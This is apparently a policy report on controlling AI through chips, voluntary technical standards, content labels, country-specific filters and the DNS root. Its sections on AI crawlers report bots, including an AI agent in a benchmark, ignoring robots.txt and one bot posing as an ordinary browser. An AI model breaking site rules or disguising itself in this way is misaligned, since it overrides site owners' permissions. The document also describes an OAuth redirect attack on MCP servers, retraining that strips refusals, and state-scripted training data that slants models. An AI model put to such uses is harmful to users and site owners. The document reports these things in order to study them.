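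The second reason matters most for whether a control can identify forbidden use. Chatham House points to DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors despite the chip controls. This is good evidence that a skilled company can do a lot with limited hardware, but weaker evidence that hardware no longer matters, since DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

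Its argument is persuasive for rules meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, because that capability needs less hardware every year. It is less persuasive for rules about frontier training, which still takes a huge number of chips. It doesn't apply to rules about insults, consent or medical advice, because hardware could never enforce them. The third reason concerns economic competition, which a country could lose even if its chip controls worked as intended.

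Chatham House also wants to keep hardware controls. It proposes compute thresholds, restrictions on who can send which queries to a model, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It expects all three together to be much harder to get around than one or two. That is plausible for a company that wants to train its own frontier model, since it would need chips or a cloud provider. But someone running a downloaded model on eight suitable chips doesn't need a host or a cloud provider, and has no training to report.

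## Do parties who gain nothing from a standard follow it?

Developers can ignore most technical standards without breaking any law. Anyone who hopes to restrain AI companies through protocols therefore needs to know whether people follow a standard that burdens them and mainly helps others. The internet provides about 30 years of evidence on this question.

### Four internet standards

Engineers have published several standards to fix weaknesses in the early internet:

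- HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors.
- IPv6 is a newer system of numerical addresses. The old one, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion of them.
- DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system, so a computer that looks up a bank's address can tell whether someone has tampered with the answer.
- RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce them. Other networks can then reject false announcements, which could otherwise send traffic to an impostor.

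Bucknall and colleagues show that each of these worked long before most people used it. They blame practical and economic obstacles, which depend largely on who pays and who benefits:

| Standard | Published | Adoption | Who pays and who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Widespread, but half of the most popular sites didn't use it by default in 2017 | The website pays, and its visitors get most of the benefit |
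| IPv6 | 1998 | About half of Google's users | Each network pays to run two systems until the others switch |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | About 7% of domains | The domain's owner pays, and visitors benefit if their internet provider checks the signatures |
| RPKI | 2012 | About half | The address holder signs, but benefits only if other networks check |

IPv6 isn't directly compatible with IPv4, so a network that switched early had to keep running both and gained little. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that the share of Google's users on IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026) cites lower measurements of 40% from the network company Cloudflare and 43% from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that adoption also varies a lot from place to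 place. The engineer Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube. At a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass data to each other, IPv6 was only about 10% of traffic.

DNSSEC has the weakest incentives because two parties have to act before anyone benefits. A domain's owner has to sign it, and the server that looks up addresses for a user has to check the signature. The trade site CircleID reports that in 2025 about 36% of users' lookups went through a server that checks, but owners had signed only 7% of domains. If people looked up all domains equally often, DNSSEC would protect

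0.36 × 0.07 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5% of lookups. The real share may be higher, since popular sites are more likely to sign. Whisper Security's *State of DNSSEC* found signatures on 12.6% of the top sites it counted, compared with 4.7% of all 209 million domains in its survey. Even 12.6% would bring the protected share to only about 4.5%.

An internet provider can start checking DNSSEC signatures for all its customers at once, but each domain's owner decides whether to sign. Signing also exposes the owner to a new risk. According to the domain seller Realtime Register, DigiCert, a company that sells HTTPS certificates, has refused since March 2026 to issue them for domains with DNSSEC errors, which only owners who have adopted DNSSEC can make.

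Automation would make signing easier. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) lists several national registries that already offer it, including the Swiss, Swedish and Czech ones. Most are in places with high adoption, though it's unclear whether automation caused this or followed from it. Domains ending in .com make up 42% of the world's total, and their registry can't automate without approval from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

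### How HTTPS succeeded

HTTPS had similar problems for almost two decades. Netscape, which made a popular web browser, developed a way to encrypt connections in the 1990s. The IETF took over the work and published its own version in 1999 and the HTTPS specification in 2000. Online shops adopted it because the payment card industry wouldn't let them take cards without encryption.

Most other websites faced no such pressure. A newspaper or a hobbyist had to buy a certificate and then install it, which even people with technical training found difficult. The main benefit went to readers, who seldom noticed whether a page was encrypted.

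Three changes altered websites' incentives to adopt HTTPS. Free certificates from Let's Encrypt removed the fee and much of the work. Browser warnings put websites that hadn't switched at risk of losing visitors. The US mandate made federal agencies pay for HTTPS on their websites whether or not they saw a benefit.

Suppose a small website earns €2,000 a year, and HTTPS would cost €200 a year in fees and labour without bringing in extra money. The owner has no financial reason to adopt it. If certificates become free and the remaining labour costs €20, the owner still loses a little by switching. But if browser warnings would drive away 5% of visitors, refusing would cost €100 a year, so switching makes financial sense.

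The warnings were so influential because a few companies make the browsers that nearly everyone uses. Those companies probably couldn't have acted much earlier. When certificates were expensive, warning people about most websites would have taught them to ignore the warnings.

Most website owners had nothing against encryption and wanted visitors, so getting them to adopt HTTPS meant overcoming indifference, which is easier than overcoming hostility. Even fraudsters could adopt it and continue their fraud.

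### Authorisation on MCP servers

MCP's optional authorisation rules give the developer of a server extra work, while much of the benefit goes to the people whose data the server holds. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet:

| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
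| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, the method in the MCP specification | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One was a company's customer database, which let anyone who connected read more than 5,000 records.

Zhou and colleagues found that 115 of the 119 servers they tested for flaws (96.6%) had one in automatic registration, a feature that lets new client software register itself. This sample is much smaller than the group it came from. The feature was advertised by 1,118 of the OAuth servers, but only 119 were left after the researchers removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test. They checked each one for nine types of flaw, and all 119 had at least one.

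For example, some servers let anyone register a program with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send a victim a link to the server's real approval page. If the victim approved, the server would send the attacker the code needed to get into the victim's account.

The 96.6% applies only to the servers tested, which all had automatic registration and made up about 5% of the OAuth servers. But it shows that developers who adopt a security standard may still implement it badly. In November 2025, MCP's maintainers made a different registration method the preferred option. They kept automatic registration as a fallback so that older software would still work, but this also lets developers put off replacing it.

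*Exposed by Design* (2026) found even less use of OAuth, which was missing from 380 of the 414 servers it audited. In a wider group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that appeared to let a stranger run commands on the server's computer without logging in. The two studies chose their servers differently, so comparing them can't show whether security is improving.

### AI crawlers and robots.txt

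Search engines had a good reason to respect robots.txt, the file that lists the crawlers a website wants to keep out. They needed pages to index, and website owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent them. AI companies send far fewer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare's figures from mid-2025, when Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for each visitor it sent back. OpenAI's crawler collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

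As more websites used robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers, the crawlers increasingly ignored it. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% earlier. Digiday reports that the share had reached 30% by the last quarter. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge AI bots, so it benefits if people think robots.txt doesn't work.

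Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a violation. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to this bot because a person made the request, and Perplexity takes a similar view of its own bot. TollBit counts these visits as violations. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in their robots.txt files, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*.

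Independent researchers found a similar split among companies. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put coded pages on their own websites between September and November 2026, asked AI services questions about the pages and recorded every visit. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's bot had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. The bots of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI never requested it. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the study did not test whether the bots would obey a restriction.

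An AI agent may read a website's rules and still break them. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents collect web data lawfully, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT read the rules in robots.txt every time but followed them in only 14.2% of cases.

A gatekeeper such as Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic, can block crawlers that would ignore a text file such as robots.txt. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default. Since September 2026, the default for websites that join Cloudflare has been to block crawlers that collect training data or act for AI agents from any page with advertising. Search crawlers are still allowed. This blocking doesn't depend on the crawler's operator choosing to comply, but Cloudflare has to recognise the crawler. That may be difficult with xAI's bot, which Chen and colleagues found posing as an ordinary browser and connecting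 from more than a thousand networks.

Many publishers would lose too much by refusing AI crawlers. Daily Maverick's *‘Extraction without compensation’* (2026) describes a study of 263 South African news sites, in which only 30.4% of the sites, mostly the larger ones, blocked any AI crawler. A publisher that wants to stay out of Google's AI summaries may have to leave ordinary Google search as well. Google has the most control over access here, and it is also one of the companies that want the content.

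The file can still help a publisher in court, because it leaves a dated record that the publisher refused permission. Publishers have cited such records in lawsuits in Canada, the United States and Britain.

### Content credentials on social media

C2PA's signed records are also voluntary, and they are useful only if platforms keep them and show viewers what they contain. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this in September with ten popular AI tools. They generated 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, 15 of which carried C2PA records or other machine-readable signs of AI. They then uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for labels a day later:

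| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| X | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Total | 59 | 36 | 61% |

When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the original signals were gone. The main exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently attached a record of its own label. So someone who saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another will often remove its credentials without meaning to.

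Labelling is also incomplete where mistakes could do the most harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts, most of them from searches on subjects such as floods, wars and politics. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers found, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and the researchers had to judge by eye which posts were fake.

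Platforms have mixed incentives to label AI content. A label may prevent a scandal, but some studies suggest people engage less with posts labelled as AI, which could reduce advertising revenue. Even so, the results are better than in a test that the publication Indicator ran earlier in 2026, when Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads. The two tests used different AI tools, which may explain part of the improvement.

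Deliberate removal of the record is harder to deal with. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a platform could deter it only by treating a missing record as suspicious, which would also cast doubt on most genuine photographs.

### Compulsory labels in China and Europe

Some governments now require companies to label AI-generated content. China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026). Services must add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find it. If the hidden label is missing but a platform detects other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI.

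There don't seem to be any independent figures on how well Chinese companies comply. The test by Rijsbosch and colleagues provides limited evidence from two Chinese-owned tools, CapCut and Kling AI. Files from both carried metadata and visible watermarks. This is consistent with the Chinese rules, but a visible watermark also advertises the tool. The platforms labelled only one of the seven uploads from Kling AI, so marking a file achieves little if the platform receiving it doesn't read the mark.

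The EU's rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI output, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose this. Providers had until 2 December to make systems already on the market comply. When Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their test in September, most of the tools were already marking their output, but many marks were lost before they reached viewers. The test was too early to show how many companies are breaking the law now.

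The EU puts less pressure on platforms at that stage. The Digital Services Act lists labelling deepfakes as one way for large platforms to reduce risks, but doesn't strictly require it. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which could cover many people who post deepfakes. Other users may dispute whether an edited picture counts as AI-generated, a question that *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes as one of the hardest in labelling.

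China's rules therefore put more of the burden on the companies that control what viewers see. Researchers could test whether this works by uploading the same 17 files to Chinese platforms.

### Cases that don't fit the pattern

In most of these cases, people followed a standard because they benefited from it or because someone who controlled access required it. Neither pressure works on someone who doesn't need that access. A person who makes a deepfake with a downloaded model and sends it to a private chat group doesn't need Instagram to accept it. An AI company that already has enough training data can ignore a publisher's threat to block its crawler.

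OSI, the rival that lost to TCP/IP, is a counter-example because governments in the United States and Europe insisted on it and their mandates still faded. The committees behind OSI tried to write complete specifications before anyone had working versions. Their efforts to reconcile competing interests also made the design so complicated that companies struggled to build compatible products. Government departments could hardly refuse TCP/IP when it was the system that worked. Insisting on a standard seems to help only if people can comply without unreasonable expense or effort and the gatekeeper can manage without those who don't comply.

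Anthropic's bot is an exception of a different kind. It checks robots.txt even though nobody forces it to and being refused access to a site could leave Claude with a worse answer. Anthropic may be protecting its reputation, avoiding lawsuits or acting on principle. Some companies, then, do follow rules that can make their products worse. Publishers can't rely on this, because a company can change its mind. OpenAI's documentation used to say that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt, but PPC Land reports that the company removed that commitment in December 2025.

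## How far do laws and values differ, and can one AI system satisfy them all?

A company that wanted to follow every country's rules might find that some contradict each other. How often this happens depends on how much laws and values differ and on whether one AI system can behave differently for different people.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of moral differences between countries, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game to ask people what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed. In each scene, someone would die whether the car swerved or stayed on course, and the player chose who. The scenes differed in nine ways, including how many people were in danger, how old they were and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

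For each factor, the researchers calculated

effect = chance of sparing one kind of character − chance of sparing the other

When choosing between a younger and an older group, players saved the younger one about three times in four, an effect of 0.49. They also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their nine results were. This produced a Western cluster with North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one with Latin America and France. Players in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less strongly than players in the other two did. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Most of these differences are in how strongly players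 prefer an option, and far fewer are in which option they prefer.

A common criticism is that we can learn little about policy from choices in such strange dilemmas. Players knew exactly who would die, which a real car couldn't know, and a carmaker can save more lives with better brakes than with a rule about whom to hit. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that the players, who were volunteers, don't represent their countries and probably resemble people who are online and like technology.

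Governments may also reject a popular choice. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age, although most players did. The study is good evidence that moral views vary by region, but a regulator can't use it to determine which rules a country would accept.

### Surveys, and disagreement within countries

The World Values Survey interviews representative samples rather than volunteers. Its seventh wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) explains that the organisers translate the questions into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's people.

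*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used this survey to score ten countries from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Nigeria scored 1.94, China 2.55, Germany 3.38 and the United States 3.52. Japan had the highest score, 4.07, although the Moral Machine put it in the same cluster as Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Which countries look alike depends on the questions asked, so a single "Eastern" version of a chatbot would serve some of those countries badly.

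Attitudes to free speech differ a lot even among rich democracies. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Germans but only 28% of Americans said the government should be able to stop people from making statements that offend minorities. Americans also differed by age, with 40% of young adults in favour and 12% of the oldest group. Attitudes to AI vary widely too. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

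Disagreement within a country can be larger than the difference between two countries. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire in which 517 Chinese and 515 American people rated 36 statements, such as that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The two countries differed more clearly in another survey, about whether actions like divorce and euthanasia are justifiable.

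Provinces can also differ in law. In Indonesia, Aceh has Islamic criminal law, while most people in Bali are Hindu. A chatbot with a single setting for Indonesia would treat both places alike.

### Whose values language models express

Researchers have given the same kinds of surveys to language models, though the early results came from models that are now out of date. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) summarises the best-known studies, including GlobalOpinionQA, by Esin Durmus and colleagues (2023), and a study by Yan Tao and colleagues (2024). Both found that models answered most like people in the United States and other Western countries. Telling a model to answer as someone from another country moved its answers only part of the way towards that country's, and Durmus and colleagues found that this prompting sometimes produced stereotypes.

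Newer models, including Chinese ones, have the same tendency. Haslett and colleagues gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, asking each question 20 times, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people. On both surveys, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey about justifiable actions, this tilt was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the tilt only a little.

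Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested more ways of adapting a model to a country. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 countries and seven languages. They measured how far each answer was from the answers people gave, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (as different as possible). The starting point was the model's answer in English with no country mentioned. The share of this gap that a change of wording closed is

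share closed = (gap before − gap after) ÷ gap before

GPT-5.4, for example, started with a gap of 0.343. When the researchers asked it to predict what someone from the country would say, the gap fell to 0.270, so this wording closed about 21% of it. A negative number in the table means that the model moved further from the local population:

| Model | Asking in the local language | The user says which country they are from | The model predicts what someone there would say |
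|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 11% |

The improvement is at most 10% in the middle column, which is the closest to ordinary use. GPT-5.4 evidently has more information about other countries' values than it uses when it answers someone who lives there. Users may want this, since a person who mentions being from Egypt hasn't asked for the typical Egyptian opinion.

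No single answer could close the whole gap, because people in the same country disagree. If 60% of a country says yes to a question and 40% says no, a model that answers yes is still 0.4 away from the population's answers. A model could do better by describing the disagreement, but this kind of survey allows only one option.

The models adjusted best to differences in religious belief, and did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high trust that Chinese people report. Surveys are also a limited test of models. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites work by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who found that models may answer differently when they can write freely or when a question's wording changes slightly.

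Language has a stronger effect on answers to political questions about particular governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders and institutions in both Chinese and English. People who compared the answers without knowing which was which judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time, as they would by chance.

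Waight and colleagues trace this to the text that models learn from. In a large public collection of Chinese web pages, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with articles that the state had written or selected. The share reached 24% among pages that mentioned certain leaders and institutions. They also studied 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favorable answers about the government in the local language than in English. Other causes could contribute to that pattern, but it suggests that a government can influence a foreign company's model without controlling the company, its chips or its protocols.

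### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

Two laws can differ without conflicting. Germany punishes people who publicly deny the Holocaust, and Thailand punishes people who insult the king. A chatbot can satisfy both laws by refusing to do either. In general, a provider can obey any number of prohibitions at once, because it can always make its product do less.

Refusals add up for users if a chatbot applies every country's laws everywhere. Suppose 50 countries each forbid a different 0.2% of the requests that people make. The chatbot would refuse 10% of requests, and almost all of those refusals would be for things that are legal where the user lives.

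A company can easily comply with the EU's bans on certain AI practices by leaving the banned features out of its product worldwide, and few chatbot users would miss them. The AI Act forbids, among other things, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

Laws conflict when one requires something that another forbids. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It is hard to see how a model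 could meet both countries' requirements while giving everyone the same answers.

| Two rules | Can one service obey both? |
|---|---|
| Germany bans Holocaust denial; Thailand bans insults to the king | Yes, by refusing both everywhere |
| China's regulator wants human-like AI companions to notice users' distress; the EU bans inferring emotions at work and school | Yes, by keeping the companion out of workplaces and schools |
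| China requires AI to uphold socialist values; US agencies must buy ideologically neutral models | Not with the same answers for everyone |
| China requires providers to report users' illegal activity to the authorities; the EU restricts giving personal data to foreign authorities | Not if the provider applies both rules to the same user |

The second pair includes rules for human-like AI services that China's regulator drafted in December 2025. They would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The European ban covers only certain settings, so the two sets of rules could conflict only there.

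The last two conflicts disappear if the laws apply to different people. China's 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can run one service there and another in Europe. This doesn't work when a court claims worldwide authority, as Austrian courts could in the Facebook case.

### One chatbot in Germany, China and Indonesia

A company that wants to offer the same chatbot in all three countries would need permission in China, where a provider has to pass a security assessment and register its service before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 AI services and 306 apps that had registered by November 2025. The Chinese government has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, so an American company would probably need a Chinese partner.

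The company would then have to decide how to handle requests like these:

| Request | Germany | China | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 | Answer | Refuse or avoid the subject | Answer |
| An article denying the Holocaust | Refuse, since publishing it is a crime | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| A joke insulting the Prophet Muhammad | Usually legal | Probably refuse, to avoid stirring up ethnic hatred | Refuse, since publishing it could be a crime |
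| Instructions for making a biological weapon | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The company could fairly easily refuse the article and the joke everywhere, and many companies would do so anyway. But if it refused the first request everywhere, German schoolchildren couldn't use the chatbot to study a major event in modern history, so the company needs some way to treat countries differently.

The cheapest way for one AI system to follow different countries' rules is a filter based on location. The provider looks up the country of the user's internet address, and a second program checks each request and answer against that country's rules. If this program is a model with a tenth of the chatbot's parameters, it adds roughly 10% to the computing cost. The provider can change the filter in a day without retraining the chatbot.

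Writing a good filter is harder. German law generally forbids displaying a swastika but makes exceptions for teaching, research and art, so a filter that blocked the word "swastika" would interfere with history lessons. The company would need to keep paying people who know each country's law and language, because both change.

Some providers appear to use filters already. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes refusals that a model writes from error messages and standard replies, which may come from a program outside the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims that criticise China and also found signs of censorship by a provider.

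A filter can only block or replace an answer. To vary the chatbot's advice by country, for example on whether an adult should obey their parents, the company can write separate instructions for each one. These take almost no effort to write, but results from Wedgwood and colleagues suggest they might have little effect. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal calculations directly. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried this with three open models and four cultures in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. Moving a model along one of two cultural dimensions often moved it along the other as well. The two are also correlated among people, so a company that made its chatbot more respectful of religion for Indonesia might unintentionally change its answers on other subjects.

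Separate models give the company the most control. Changing a model's slant can take little data. When Waight and colleagues trained the open-weight model Llama 2 on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state, its answers became more favorable to the Chinese government on almost 80% of the questions. Maintaining the models takes more work. If the company updates three models every month, it has to run 36 rounds of testing a year, and it has to fix a security flaw found in one model in all of them.

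A model made for one region isn't necessarily better at representing it. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a model specialised in Arabic, on questions about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. It was worse than all four general models at predicting what people there would say. Jais is much smaller than those models, so the result may be due more to its size than to its specialisation.

The company could probably serve Germany and Indonesia with one model and two filters. It would need a separate service for China, and perhaps a separate model, because the forbidden subjects there are so broad and the regulator checks how models answer. The separation would be due more to Chinese law than to Chinese morality, since the models that Chinese companies sell at home already answer moral questions much as American ones do.

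### Travellers, diasporas and shared work

All three methods require the company to know which country's rules should apply to a user. A German visiting Shanghai might ask the chatbot about Tiananmen Square. If the company goes by her current location, she loses access to answers she could read at home. If it goes by the country where she opened her account, it gives forbidden information to someone in China. The company may also get a user's location wrong, because a VPN can make someone in Jakarta appear to be in Berlin.

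Language is an even worse guide to which rules apply. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese student in Berlin who asks it a question in Chinese may therefore get an answer suited to Beijing's rules, as may Chinese speakers in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, where China's rules for AI services don't apply either. A German tourist in Beijing who asks in English may get an answer that doesn't follow those rules.

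Waight and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiment with Llama 2. They trained it on articles in the simplified characters used in mainland China. The training also made its answers more favorable to the Chinese government when they asked questions in the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and to a lesser extent in Japanese and Korean.

Work shared across borders has no single location. Suppose a designer in Berlin and a writer in Jakarta use the chatbot to edit the same comic, and the designer asks for a joke about religion. The request is legal in Germany, but the joke also appears on the writer's screen in Indonesia. The company could protect itself from prosecution by applying both countries' rules to any document with users in both, but the designer would then lose freedoms because of where her colleague lives. Each collaborator in another country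 would add another set of rules.

A business can also use the chatbot in one country to write for people in another. If a Munich advertising agency asks for slogans to use in Jakarta, the filter applies German law because the customer is in Germany. The agency has to check Indonesian law itself, as it would if a person had written the slogans.

### Political refusals in downloaded models

Filters and instructions stay with the company that runs the service. What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets that too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community. Changing only the political target of a request affected how often models refused, even among open-weight models.

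Models from China refuse political questions far more often than others do. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused at these rates:

| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |

The other five models had refusal rates between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models refused much less often on less sensitive subjects, so a general lack of ability can't explain the difference. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four Chinese models, was released before the 2023 rules took effect. This pattern fits the theory that regulation causes the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove it.

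Chinese law doesn't produce the same result in every model. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive prompts (about 0.1%), while DeepSeek's R1 showed a strong pattern of censorship. Companies can put a restriction in the model or in the service around it, and Alibaba may have relied more on the service.

Researchers disagree about how well these restrictions survive when someone builds a new model from an old one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that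 the evidence showed they existed. The outcome may depend on what else the new model was trained on. For example, a model trained only on R1's mathematics answers is unlikely to reproduce R1's answers about Xinjiang.

Developers can also remove restrictions deliberately. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had trained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. This extra training used about 40,000 prompts, a tiny amount compared with R1's original training data. Others can use the same method to remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

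Many people who download a model will never retrain it, and they may not realise that they should. Users can easily notice a refusal but not a false answer. Pan and Xu found that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A German student who had never heard of Liu could easily believe it.

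## Would other states accept the controls, and who should hold them?

A control that catches every offender can still fail if other states refuse to accept it. The internet's clearest technical chokepoint is the root of the domain name system, and governments that deeply distrust each other have shared it for decades.

### How the United States gave up its check on the root

The root is a small public file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .ru, and the servers responsible for it. When someone visits a Russian website, roughly this happens:

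1. Their computer sends the site's name to a lookup server, which usually belongs to their internet provider.
2. The lookup server asks one of the root servers, which hold copies of the file, where to find .ru.
3. It then asks a .ru server for the site's numerical address.

Lookup servers store the root's answer for up to two days. If someone deleted .ru from the root zone file, Russian websites would keep running, but within two days most of the world couldn't find them by name.

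In 1998 the US government handed management of this system to ICANN, a nonprofit organisation in California. ICANN decided on changes, the Commerce Department's NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, and the American company Verisign published the new file. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, NTIA could refuse a change but never did. It did sometimes apply pressure. In 2005 it asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a domain for pornography, after thousands of people complained. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it in 2011.

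NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) calls the agency's role largely clerical but acknowledges that it had "long been a source of irritation to foreign governments". Some of those governments wanted the United Nations or the International Telecommunication Union to take over. In 2014 NTIA offered to give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Critics in Congress feared that hostile governments would gain influence, and four US states sued to stop the handover. The states lost, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

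ICANN also took over the contract with Verisign, as IP-Watch's *Last formal tie to historic US internet control is cut* (2016) reports. Governments can advise ICANN, but their officials can't vote on its board, and 60% of the board can vote to reject advice that no government opposed. ICANN stayed in California, so American courts still have authority over it, which they have used carefully. In August 2016, an appeals court refused to let people who had won damages against Iran over terrorist attacks take the .ir domain as payment. The court held that this would harm other people who depended on the system.

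### Ukraine's request in 2022

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, arrange the cancellation of the security certificates of websites that used them, and shut down root servers in Russia, according to a reply from ICANN's chief executive (Marby, 2022). Ukraine also sent its demand to Europe's address registry, according to The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand*.

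Marby refused within two days. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* reports that he wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* suggests that the request also overestimated ICANN's powers. For example, ICANN doesn't issue certificates. Marby also argued that one-sided disconnection would permanently damage trust in the system. IP Twins, which sells domain name services, argued that such a disconnection would also encourage sanctioned countries to adopt alternative systems.

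A country could easily leave ICANN's root, because anyone can copy the root file. Russia passed a law in 2019 to set up its own national domain name system. If ICANN had deleted .ru, Russian internet providers could have switched to a copy that still listed it. Russians would have kept their access to the rest of the internet, but most foreigners could not have reached Russian sites by name, including independent ones. Deletion might work only once, because other governments that feared the same treatment could have switched to Russia's copy or made their own. Over time the copies would probably have diverged, until the same name led to different websites in different countries.

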